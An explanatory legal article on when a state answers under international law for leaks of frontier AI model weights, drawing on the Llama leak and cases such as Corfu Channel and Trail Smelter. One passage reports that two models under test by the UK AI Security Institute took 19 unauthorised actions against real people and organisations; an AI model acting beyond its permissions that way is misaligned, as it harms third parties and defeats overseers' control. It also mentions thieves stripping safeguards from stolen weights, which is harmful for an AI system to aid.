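# State responsibility under international law for leaks of frontier AI model weights

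## What a weight leak is and when a state answers for one

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state has wronged another state and what it must then do to put matters right. Its rules grew out of disputes over things like seized ships, polluted rivers and embassies that a host government failed to guard. Lawyers now have to work out how these rules apply when an AI company loses control of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day, and someone uses the lost copy to do harm in another country. No court has decided such a case. Much of the legal framework is settled, and most of the uncertainty is about applying it to the facts of a leak.

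### What weights are and why a copy is enough

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a set of files containing numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model produces good output. To run the finished model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights in a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text.

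Nearly everything the developer paid for ends up in those files. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Yet a model with 65 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up only about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Whoever holds a copy of the weights still needs the model's architecture (the plan by which the numbers combine), software to carry it out, and enough chips, owned or rented. But the holder doesn't have to repeat the training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, points out that a competitor with stolen weights can reuse the model, train it further or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost.

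A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close accounts and fix faults for every user at once, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machine. Many of the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the unconstrained version at scale.

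### Why nobody can undo a leak

A copy of a model's weights matches the original bit for bit, so the thousandth copy works as well as the first, and making each one takes only storage and bandwidth. Copying leaves the original where it was, so the owner may not notice the loss. Nobody counts the copies, and a thief who hands back a drive or promises to delete a file cannot prove that no other copy exists. By contrast, if thieves take plutonium from a store, inspectors can weigh what is missing, recover it and know that the danger has passed.

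The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when hosting platforms remove a model, casual wrongdoers have trouble finding it, but motivated ones can still get it from anyone who stored or reposted it. In its study of models with published weights, the US telecommunications agency NTIA likewise concluded that a developer cannot rescind access, because people who have downloaded the files can pass them on by other means.

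In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. A leaked frontier model may therefore lose much of its advantage fairly soon, though that does not help a country attacked in the meantime.

### The Llama leak of 2023

The best-known leak so far is that of Meta's first Llama model. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered the model, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to request access and accept a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the entire package on the forum 4chan.

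The link used BitTorrent, a protocol in which people downloading a file also send pieces of it to one another, so there was no central server that Meta could have had shut down. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that various torrents soon offered the model. Someone filed a request to add a torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, the code-hosting site. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and defended its practice of sharing models with researchers.

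Meta relied mainly on copyright to fight the spread. In a notice dated 20 March 2023, it asked GitHub to cut off access to one repository (a project's collection of files) and said that all or most of the copies other users had made of it infringed in the same way (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

The takedown requests cleared hundreds of pages from a site where ordinary developers would look first, but they could not remove the torrents or the copies on private disks. By then, people were already adapting the model to modest hardware. Mondaq's *Llama Drama* describes users who ran the 65-billion-weight version on a single data-centre chip and the 13-billion-weight version on a laptop.

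The Llama leak shows how weights can leak, but it is a poor guide to the legal consequences. The model was weak by the standards of 2026, no law at the time singled out such weights for protection, and Meta published later Llama models for anyone to download. The legal problem concerns covered weights, meaning the weights of models powerful enough that a law or treaty requires their protection. Below, "leak" means any loss of exclusive control over covered weights.

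### Theft, insiders and careless release

Theft means that someone with no right of access copies the weights, for example by breaking into a company's network. Possible thieves range from amateur hackers to the intelligence services of powerful states, and research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable of them. As of December 2025, no weight theft had been publicly confirmed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, a later breach at the hosting company Fireworks AI reached some customers' "incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

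In an insider leak, someone with access to the weights copies them or passes them on without permission. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that building a large model takes many teams, and that many of their members end up with access to the weights. Its first line of defence is to give access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they need it. The Llama leak was probably an insider leak. According to Futurism's *Loose Lips*, the most likely source was someone Meta had given early access, though that person need not have been an employee.

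In a negligent release, the company itself lets the weights out, on purpose or by mistake, without the care that the model's dangers required. Publishing weights is not wrong in itself, since it lets poorer institutions build on expensive models and outside researchers look for flaws. The fault lies in skipping the tests that would have revealed the danger. For an open release, these tests need to cover what a hostile user could do by retraining the model, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are out.

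In all these cases, whoever ends up with the copy can do the same things with it. The cases differ in who was at fault, and so in what the government might have done to prevent the leak.

### The two elements of a wrongful act

The claim considered here is brought by the injured state, which suffers harm from the use of the leaked weights, against the home state, which has jurisdiction over the company or facility that held them. The rules for such a claim come from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, adopted in 2001 and later published with a commentary (International Law Commission, 2007). The Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001 and commended them to governments, and lawyers now generally regard them, with a few exceptions, as customary law, which binds states because states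 follow it in practice and accept it as law.

Under the Articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when two conditions hold:

- some conduct, which may be an action or a failure to act, is attributable to the state; and
- that conduct breaches an international obligation in force for the state at the time.

This much is settled law.

Attribution is the legal test for treating a person's or company's conduct as the conduct of a state. Under the general rule, only the conduct of government organs, and of those who act under their direction, instigation or control, is attributed to the state. A private lab's poor security is therefore not, as such, an act of its home state. The International Law Commission observes that a state could in theory answer for everything its nationals and companies do, but international law is much narrower.

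A state can still commit a wrong of its own by failing to act. In the Commission's example, a private crowd seizes an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure as such, but it is responsible if it failed to take all necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it. Jurists advising the League of Nations reasoned in much the same way in the 1920s, after several members of an international boundary commission were murdered in Greece.

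In a claim over leaked weights, the injured state will usually complain less about the lab than about a legislature that passed no security rules, or a regulator that had the power to inspect and didn't use it. Legislatures and regulators are organs of the state, so attribution is easy. Breach, the second element, is harder to establish because an omission is wrongful only if the state had a duty to act.

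The home state cannot defend itself by showing that its own statutes allowed everything that happened, and the injured state does not win by showing that the lab or the regulator broke those statutes. The International Court of Justice made a similar point in a 1989 dispute between the United States and Italy. It said that a local court's finding that an act was unjustified may be a valuable indication, but does not decide whether the act was arbitrary under international law. The home state must also have been bound by the obligation at the time of the leak, so an AI security treaty that it joins the following year will not normally support a claim over that leak.

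### Primary rules, secondary rules and liability without a breach

In international law, *primary rules* set out a state's obligations, such as the duty not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. The Articles contain *secondary rules*, which determine whether conduct counts as the state's own, what the state owes if it breaks a primary rule, and who may bring a claim.

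The secondary rules are the firm part of the law on leaks, because they are general and apply directly to a breach concerning AI. But neither the Articles nor any general treaty specifies how much a government must do to make companies guard their models. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, describes a patchwork of AI standards, resolutions and regional laws that are variously limited in scope, exclusive or lacking in enforcement, and argues that this fragmentation undermines any shared approach to responsibility for cross-border harm. The injured state therefore has to argue for a primary rule by analogy with older cases, such as those on sea mines and river pollution, and a home state can contest the analogy.

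Responsibility also differs from *liability* in the sense of a duty to pay for harm that involved no breach. States have occasionally agreed to such a duty. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite must pay for the damage it does when it falls to the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. No comparable treaty covers AI weights, so the injured state has to prove that the home state breached a duty, not just that the model behind an attack came from a lab there. If the home state took every measure reasonably available to it and a first-rate intelligence service stole the weights anyway, the victims may have no claim against it, however large their losses.

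### A worked example

The following facts are fictional.

A private lab in State A trains a model with covered weights. The intelligence service of State C breaks into the lab's network and copies them. The weights later appear online, where anyone can download them. A criminal gang in State D takes a copy, removes the safeguards and uses the model to attack hospital computer systems in State B. State A is the home state and State B is the injured state.

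Two variants keep the gang and the hospitals and change only how the weights get out. In the first, State C plays no part, and an employee of the lab posts the weights. In the second, the lab publishes the weights itself without adequate testing.

State B may well have complaints against others. The theft by State C's intelligence service is the act of a state organ, and State D may have done too little about the gang. Both could be hard to pursue, since State B would first have to prove who broke in and where the gang operated. State A is easier to identify, and in the variants no foreign service stands between its lab and the leak. Whether State B has a good claim against State A depends on these questions, which a legal adviser on either side would take in order:

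1. Whose conduct counts as the conduct of State A: that of the lab, the employee, the thief, or only that of its own officials?
2. Which international duty, if any, did State A owe to State B?
3. What did State A know, or what should it have known, and how much care did it owe as a result?
4. Did its measures against theft, insiders and careless release meet that standard?
5. What did State A have to do once the weights were out, and did it do so?
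6. Can State B connect the leak to the harm in its hospitals, given that State C and the gang acted in between?
7. What reparation (restitution, compensation or satisfaction) can State A make when nobody can recall the weights?
8. Which court or other body could hear the claim, and how could State B enforce the result?

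## Whose conduct counts: the company, the insider, the thief and the state

The leak from State A involved the managers who ran the lab's security, the intelligence officers who copied the weights and, in one variant, the employee who posted them. The Articles on State Responsibility list the situations in which conduct like theirs counts as a state's. A state is not responsible for conduct outside that list unless it has given a special undertaking.

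The attribution rules are well settled. International courts and other bodies had referred to the Articles and their commentary 154 times by January 2010, according to the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012). Applying the rules to an AI lab still requires some argument.

### State organs and bodies with public powers

Under Article 4, anything a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state. Organs include legislatures, ministries, courts, regulators, police forces and officials of every rank. They also include provincial and local authorities, even where the constitution gives the central government no power over them. In 1999, as Arizona prepared to execute a German national, Walter LaGrand, the International Court of Justice held that a state is responsible for the actions of its competent authorities,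 "whatever they may be", and that the governor of Arizona had to respect the international undertakings of the United States.

The federal point matters for AI because states or provinces may regulate it where the national legislature has not. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted in September that the US Congress had passed no law on how companies should report AI incidents, although some US states had. If State A is a federation that leaves lab security to its provinces, a provincial inspector's failure to act is attributable to State A.

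The lab in the example is a private company, so it is not a state organ. However, a body that in fact works as part of the government counts as an organ even if the state's own law calls it private.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The commentary to the Articles gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for how the company uses those powers, but not for its ordinary business, such as selling tickets. Training a model and selling access to it is also ordinary business. Permitting that business, or regulating it in detail, would not bring a lab under Article 5, because the law has to confer public authority on the company. Article 5 might apply if State A's law gave a private auditor the power to enter labs and demand copies of their models, and the auditor then lost one.

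### Instructions, direction and control

Under Article 8, private conduct counts as the state's if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high threshold for control in *Nicaragua* (1986), which concerned US support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support but refused to treat everything the contras did as US conduct. That would have required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place.

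The appeals chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal later preferred a looser test of "overall control" in the *Tadić* case. The case concerned organised armed groups, so it is a weak precedent for a software company. The International Court of Justice kept its own, stricter test in its 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment.

Governments have influence over frontier labs. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the US framework for reviewing new models is voluntary in name only. Even if that is right, State B would have to show that the government controlled the particular conduct it complains about. A ministry's power to delay a product launch does not give it control over who can access the lab's servers. But if the ministry told the lab to publish its weights, or to move them to a badly guarded data centre, Article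 8 would cover the lab's compliance.

The same test applies to the insider. An employee who posts the weights out of conviction or spite acts for neither state. If State C's intelligence service recruited the employee and told them what to copy, the copying is State C's act. State B would need evidence of that link, since tribunals expect a claimant to identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the state.

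### The Tehran Hostages judgment

The lab's carelessness is normally not an act of State A, so State B has to base its claim on what State A's officials failed to do. The leading example of such a claim is the International Court of Justice case *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), usually called the Tehran Hostages judgment.

In November 1979 militants overran the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice treated the initial seizure as the act of private individuals, but held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy and bring the seizure to a prompt end. After the seizure, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue, to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities followed this policy. The Court held that official approval of the occupation and the decision to prolong it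 had turned it into an act of the Iranian state.

State B's claim would follow the first part of this reasoning, with State A's failure to regulate the lab, inspect it or act on a warning taking the place of Iran's failure to protect the embassy. The analogy is weaker on the duty, because treaties expressly required Iran to protect the embassy and its staff, and State B has no such treaty to rely on.

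The second part corresponds to Article 11, under which private conduct becomes the state's "if and to the extent that" the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. Praise is not enough, and the commentary notes that governments often express general approval of conduct without taking responsibility for it. If a minister in State A calls the lab's release of its weights a triumph for open science, that is probably just praise. It would be different if the ministry learned that criminals were using the model and then began hosting the files on its own servers.

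Adoption fits the theft of weights less well than the occupation of an embassy. An occupation goes on from day to day, so a government can decide to prolong it, but once a thief has copied the weights and posted them online, State A has little left to prolong. The rule may be more useful against State C, if a freelance hacker stole the weights and State C later claimed the operation as its own. The commentary suggests that adoption can settle doubts about who was in control, and cites as a possible example Adolf Eichmann's capture in Argentina in 1960 by a group that Israel described as volunteers.

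### When the government holds the copy

State B has a much easier argument on attribution if State A's own officials lost the weights.

A state-owned lab, unlike a research unit inside a ministry, is not an organ of the state just because the state owns it. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which hears disputes arising from the 1979 revolution, did not attribute a seizure of property by Iran's national oil company to the state, because nothing proved that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases it did attribute a company's conduct to the state, because the company was exercising public powers or the state was using its control to achieve a particular result. State B would need evidence of one or the other in a state-owned lab's handling of its weights.

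A state may hold its own copy of a model's weights for military or national-security use. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on the classified network of its Venado supercomputer. Running a model on the laboratory's own chips requires a copy of the weights on its machine. In 2026, according to The Standard's *Microsoft xAI and Google will share AI models with US govt*, the Pentagon reached agreements with seven AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks. If a soldier mislaid a copy of the weights, that would be the state's own conduct. If a contractor ran the servers, State B would first have to find out who had custody of the copy and under what powers.

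*A government evaluator.* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and describes agreements that support testing in classified environments. Developers frequently reduce or remove a model's safeguards for these tests. If the weights of such a model leaked, the gang in State D would have fewer safeguards to remove. The announcement does not specify whether CAISI receives the weights or uses the models remotely.

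An evaluator can also cause harm without leaking anything. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that two models it was testing had taken against real people and organisations. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key cyber-safety filters. Because the institute is a government body, those decisions were the United Kingdom's own conduct, whether or not they breached any duty.

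A deliberate leak by an official is harder to classify. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of officials who exceed their authority or disobey orders, if they act in their official capacity. In the *Caire* case of 1929, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that their status gave them.

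An evaluator who copies weights with official credentials also uses means that come with the job. State A would reply that someone secretly selling a file does not pretend to act for the government. State A probably has the stronger argument, because the commentary excludes the private acts of people who happen to be officials. But winning it would gain State A little if the agency gave too many people access or kept no record of who copied what, because State B could base its claim on that failure instead.

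### What the US order of June 2026 gives the government

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government "access to covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

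The order never mentions weights. "Access" could mean an account through which officials use a model on the company's servers, or a copy of the files. The order makes access subject to appropriate cybersecurity and insider-risk protection, which would be sensible in either case.

The administration has not published the framework. Axios (2026) reported in August that models under review would be stored in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who was using them. The government may therefore receive the weights, but the environments could equally belong to the companies. In September, Axios reported that industry sources still did not know who would review the models or have access to them.

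A claim against the United States could depend heavily on whether officials receive the weights or only use the model. If they only use the model, the weights stay with the lab, and the injured state must still argue that the government failed to regulate or supervise a private company. Officials would still learn from the review how dangerous the model was, which bears on how much care the state owed. If officials receive the weights, their own carelessness with the copy is the conduct of the United States.

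The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the United States. That may stop someone from relying on it in an American court, but it does not block a claim under international law.

### Whether State C's theft was unlawful

Even with proof that State C's intelligence service broke into the lab, it is unclear whether the break-in violated international law. On the traditional view, peacetime spying is not in itself a violation, although a state's methods may break some other rule.

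The obvious candidate is sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes how governments disagree about applying it to computer networks. Many Western governments hold a position close to the one in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations.

| Position | Supporters | Is copying weights a breach if the lab's systems keep working? |
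|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access by a foreign state violates sovereignty | France, the African Union; Austria extends this to industrial cyber espionage | Yes |
| A violation requires physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions | The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, Japan, most Western states | Usually not |
| Sovereignty is not yet a separate rule for cyber operations, though coercive intervention is unlawful | United Kingdom | Probably not, since the theft forces no decision on the government |
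| Cyber operations may violate international law "in certain circumstances" | United States | Unclear |

Kurosaki argues that customary law is moving towards the first position. The African Union's statement represents 55 states, and governments that now treat weights as a national security asset have a new reason to want the protection. China and Russia invoke sovereignty and are often accused of violating it, but Kurosaki points out that a state that denies an intrusion is not claiming a right to intrude.

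Even so, majority support is not enough to create customary law, which requires consistent practice that states accept as law, including the states whose interests are specially affected. The United States and the United Kingdom have strong reasons to protect their own intelligence operations. State A therefore cannot count on a finding that the theft was unlawful. If State A has itself taken the British position, it would have to abandon that position before claiming that the theft broke international law.

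A finding against State C would also not be enough to establish State B's claim. Breaking into a lab in State A may violate State A's sovereignty, but it does not violate State B's. State B would need to show that State C breached a duty owed to State B itself, for example by knowingly helping the gang.

### Why the theft does not excuse State A

State A cannot use the fact that it was also a victim as a general defence, because State B is complaining about State A's own omissions, not about the break-in. Iran was likewise responsible for failing to protect the embassy, even though militants carried out the attack.

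The closest formal excuse is *force majeure*, in Article 23. It applies when an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to perform an obligation. An arbitral tribunal applied this rule when it rejected France's claim to have a lighthouse restored. Greece had requisitioned the lighthouse from a French company in 1915, and enemy action later destroyed it.

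State A's position is different if its duty was to take reasonable care. It could still pass security rules and inspect labs even if a skilled intelligence service made it impossible to keep the weights secret. If State A took that care, it committed no breach and needs no excuse. If it did not, *force majeure* will rarely help, because the excuse does not cover situations caused by a state's own neglect, or duties that were merely difficult or expensive to perform. State A would also struggle to call the theft unforeseen, given the published warnings about data-centre security.

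## Which duty a leak could breach

To hold State A responsible for what its regulators and legislators failed to do, State B must identify a duty that State A owed it. The Corfu Channel duty, the prevention duty and the duty to protect life are all established in customary law or human rights treaties. But it is unsettled whether any of them covers a leaked file and the harm that someone later does with it in another country, so State B can argue only by analogy that one does.

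### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through a strait close to the Albanian coast. The Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines in 1944, checked it again in early 1945 and considered it safe. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Bay of Saranda, and the other destroyer, *Volage*, struck another after taking her in tow. By the British count, 44 men died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the same area.

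The United Kingdom argued that Albania had laid the mines, or that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's connivance, or that Albania had at least known about them. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) quickly dismissed the first claim, since Albania had no navy and the British offered no evidence. The case against Yugoslavia rested mainly on a former naval officer's testimony that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships. The Court found the evidence too uncertain for so grave a charge and concluded that the minelayers remained unknown.

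The remaining issue was knowledge. The Court held that a state does not necessarily know of every unlawful act in its territory, and that control of the territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. But because a victim often cannot collect evidence inside another state's borders, it may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

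Albania had kept a close watch on the strait and had fired towards British cruisers that May. After the mines were found, it protested against the British sweep but not the minelaying. The minelayers must have spent at least two hours off the coast, at times within about 500 metres of it. Experts appointed by the Court sent a blacked-out boat past one of the lookout posts on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it clearly. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

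Albania therefore had to notify shipping and warn the approaching warships. Its lookouts reported the ships at about one in the afternoon, but it did nothing. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for these "grave omissions" by 11 votes to 5, according to its summary of the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). It also held unanimously that the Royal Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel without permission. That ruling should discourage an injured state from taking matters into its own hands.

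The Court derived the duty to warn from elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to let others knowingly use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". The last of these is the Corfu Channel duty. Albania's counsel had conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to warn of them. The Court therefore had little reason to explain how far that duty extends, which lawyers have disputed ever since.

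### Whose territory the attackers used

In the worked example, the gang attacks State B's hospitals from State D. If officials in State D know about the gang and do nothing to stop it, State B has a fairly standard Corfu Channel claim against State D.

The claim against State A is much weaker. The theft took place in State A, but it injured the lab and perhaps State A itself. The attack on the hospitals came later and from somewhere else. State B could argue that the thief "used" State A's territory to obtain the means of attack, but this stretches the precedent. The Albanian mines were dangerous where they lay, whereas the weights harmed nobody until someone used a copy in another country.

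State B's claim is slightly stronger in the negligent release case, because the lab publishes the weights from State A and officials may know of its plans. But putting a file online does not in itself violate State B's rights. State B would have to argue that the release and the later attack were a single use of State A's territory, and nothing in the 1949 judgment supports that.

The duty fits better if the gang rents computers in State A to run the model. *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) argues that the duty arises once a state knows, or should know, that a harmful operation originates in its territory or passes through it. The duty also fits if State A learns of the theft, understands what the model can do and tells nobody. Albania was likewise at fault for failing to warn of a danger that the Court did not find it had created. But this argument covers only what State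 A did after the leak, not the weak security that allowed it.

A further difficulty is that a criminal gang is not a state, and most rules of international law do not bind it. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the test is therefore whether the conduct would have been unlawful if the host state had done it. The manual also requires "serious adverse consequences" for the victim. Coco and de Souza Dias think that its experts borrowed this threshold from the prevention duty, and they prefer the Court's original wording. The choice makes little difference for State B. They regard cyber campaigns against health care as clearly contrary to the target state's rights, even if they cause no material damage, and an attack that shuts down hospitals would probably meet the manual's threshold as well.

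Timing matters much more, because the manual's experts thought that the duty covers only operations that are under way or, at most, imminent. On that view, State A's failure to regulate lab security in the years before the attack falls outside the duty. Coco and de Souza Dias consider this too narrow. In their view, a state that knows of a serious risk must act on it, however remote, and must have the basic laws and institutions to do so. But they accept that a state breaches the duty only when the harmful act takes place, and that the duty does not require a state to look for threats. Even on their reading, then, State B would have to show that State A had some knowledge of this kind of attack, and it would still face the problem that the gang was in State D.

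### Whether the duty binds states in cyberspace

State A may also deny that the Corfu Channel duty applies to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The group presented this as a voluntary, non-binding norm.

A later expert group added detail in 2021. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes what the group expected of states. A state has the relevant knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful activity or someone has notified it in good faith. It should then take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity. It does not have to monitor everything that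 happens on its networks.

State A would ask why governments negotiated a voluntary norm if a binding rule already covered the same conduct. The main reply, from Coco and de Souza Dias, is that general rules of international law apply to every kind of activity, including activity that uses new technology, unless states create an exception. They find no sign of such an exception here. A voluntary norm can exist alongside an older duty without replacing it.

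Their survey of government statements up to mid-2021 leans the same way:

| Position on a binding duty of diligence in cyberspace | States |
|---|---|
| Affirmed it in some form | Australia, Austria, Chile, the Czech Republic, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Estonia, Finland, France, Guatemala, Guyana, Japan, the Netherlands, Peru, South Korea |
| Rejected or questioned it | Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom |

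The statements in the first row differ in wording and strength. France described an obligation that extends to the conduct of non-state actors on its territory. The Netherlands regards due diligence as an obligation in its own right but has acknowledged that not all countries agree. The United States appears in neither row. In 2011 it listed "Cybersecurity Due Diligence" as an emerging norm, which falls short of accepting it as already binding.

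More states therefore support State B's position than oppose it, but the home state's own position matters more than the total. France could hardly deny the duty after affirming it so plainly. If the home state were the United Kingdom, State B would have to prove a customary rule that the British government has openly doubted. In June 2026 UNIDIR still found governments divided over the legal status of due diligence in cyberspace, the conduct it requires, the knowledge that triggers it and the harm threshold.

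This dispute matters less for the leak than for the attack that follows. A special rule for cyberspace is unnecessary when an employee carries the weights out of the lab on a portable drive, or when a ministry never inspected the building. On the lab's security, State B would do better to rely on a duty that does not depend on where the attackers were.

### Trail Smelter

The prevention duty is more promising in this respect. It requires due diligence to prevent significant harm to other states, even if the harm does not result from an act that violates their rights. It can apply even though the gang never entered State A, as long as the danger came from an activity under State A's jurisdiction or control.

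The classic case concerned a Canadian company's smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes drifted across the border and caused damage in the United States. In 1935 the two governments signed a convention that sent the dispute to an American, a Canadian and a Belgian arbitrator. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1941) lists the arbitrators and includes the texts of their decisions.

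In 1938 the tribunal found that the smelter had caused damage between 1932 and 1937, and it awarded compensation. In 1941 it ruled on future harm. According to InforMEA, an online portal on environmental law, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, so as to cause injury by fumes in another state. This rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct, although a private company ran the smelter.

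State B could draw on this case because a private business created a danger that crossed a border, and the state had to bring it under control. Coco and de Souza Dias point out that the tribunal also looked beyond pollution to precedents about weapons and the treatment of foreigners, and spoke of a duty to protect other states from "injurious acts by individuals" within a state's jurisdiction.

A prolonged shutdown of hospitals would be of serious consequence. Causation would be harder to prove than with fumes that drift from a known chimney to nearby fields, because State B would have to show that the gang used these particular weights and that the attack depended on them.

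State A could also object that Canada had already accepted liability by treaty. *Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)*, a collection of extracts from the convention and the award, sets out some of the questions the governments referred to the arbitrators, which concerned the measures the smelter should adopt and the compensation to be paid. The governments also promised to ensure that the decision was carried out, and the convention required the tribunal to apply US law and practice alongside international law. The tribunal was therefore giving effect to an agreement, partly by applying US domestic law, and State A has made no such agreement with State B.

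The objection weakens the award as a precedent, but it does not eliminate the duty. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the duty to prevent environmental harm to other states had become part of international law. Governments have occasionally acted on this duty. After an accident at the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged its responsibility for failing to prevent the accident through adequate regulation of its pharmaceutical industry. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) cites this as an example of due diligence. It is perhaps the closest precedent for a leak from a careless lab under a lax regulator, though the harm was again pollution.

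### Pulp Mills

Argentina brought the *Pulp Mills* case after Uruguay authorised mills on the river that forms their border. A 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, required each country to inform a joint river commission of such plans. According to the International Court of Justice's official account of the case, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)*, Uruguay issued the initial environmental authorisations without informing the commission.

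The International Court of Justice (2010) found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations of notice and consultation. By 11 votes to 3, it found no breach of the substantive obligations to protect the river. The Court considered its declaration of the procedural breach sufficient satisfaction for Argentina.

In its reasoning, the Court confirmed that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities in its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. It linked this obligation to the principle of prevention that also underlies the Corfu Channel duty. State B can cite the passage as recent and authoritative support for the prevention duty, although its reference to the environment is awkward for State B's case.

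The outcome of Pulp Mills is less encouraging for State B. A procedural breach is relatively easy to prove, because State B would only have to show that a government failed to give notice. But Uruguay's duty to notify Argentina came from a detailed treaty, and State A and State B have no similar treaty on AI. State B's main grievance is the harm to its hospitals, and Argentina lost its corresponding claim over environmental harm.

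Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, criticise the Court for drawing an artificial line between procedure and substance, which left Argentina with no remedy beyond satisfaction. According to a dissenting opinion, proper notice might have led Uruguay to choose a better site for the mills. State B could similarly argue that a government forced to assess a model's dangers and discuss them with its neighbours would have noticed the lab's poor security. The argument is sensible, but a very similar one did not persuade the majority in 2010.

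### The "physical consequences" obstacle

The International Law Commission set out the prevention duty in detail in its 2001 Prevention Articles, which are separate from the Articles on State Responsibility it adopted the same year. Neither set is a treaty. The UN General Assembly only took note of the Prevention Articles, according to a United Nations introduction by the Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject.

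Much of the text fits a leak well. It covers harm to persons, property or the environment, even between states that share no border. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. A low probability of disaster can count as a risk. The test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a government cannot escape the duty by underestimating the danger.

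The duty also continues over time. The International Law Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and notes that new scientific knowledge can reveal a risk in an activity that had seemed harmless. Storing a model's weights could likewise become a hazardous activity if later tests showed the model could break into hospital networks.

But the Prevention Articles apply only to activities that risk causing significant harm "through their physical consequences". The commentary explains that the activity itself must have a physical quality, and that the harm must flow from this quality. It gives the example of a weapons stockpile. The Articles cover the risk that the weapons will blow up by accident, because that danger comes from the explosives themselves. They do not cover the possibility that someone will use the weapons in a war, because that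 is not a consequence of storing them.

State A's lawyers would probably start with this example. Weights cause harm only when someone takes a copy and decides to use it, much as weapons do when someone fires them. The deaths of patients in State B would be physical harm, but the Prevention Articles also require the harm to flow from the physical nature of the activity in State A, and State B has no good answer to that within the Articles themselves.

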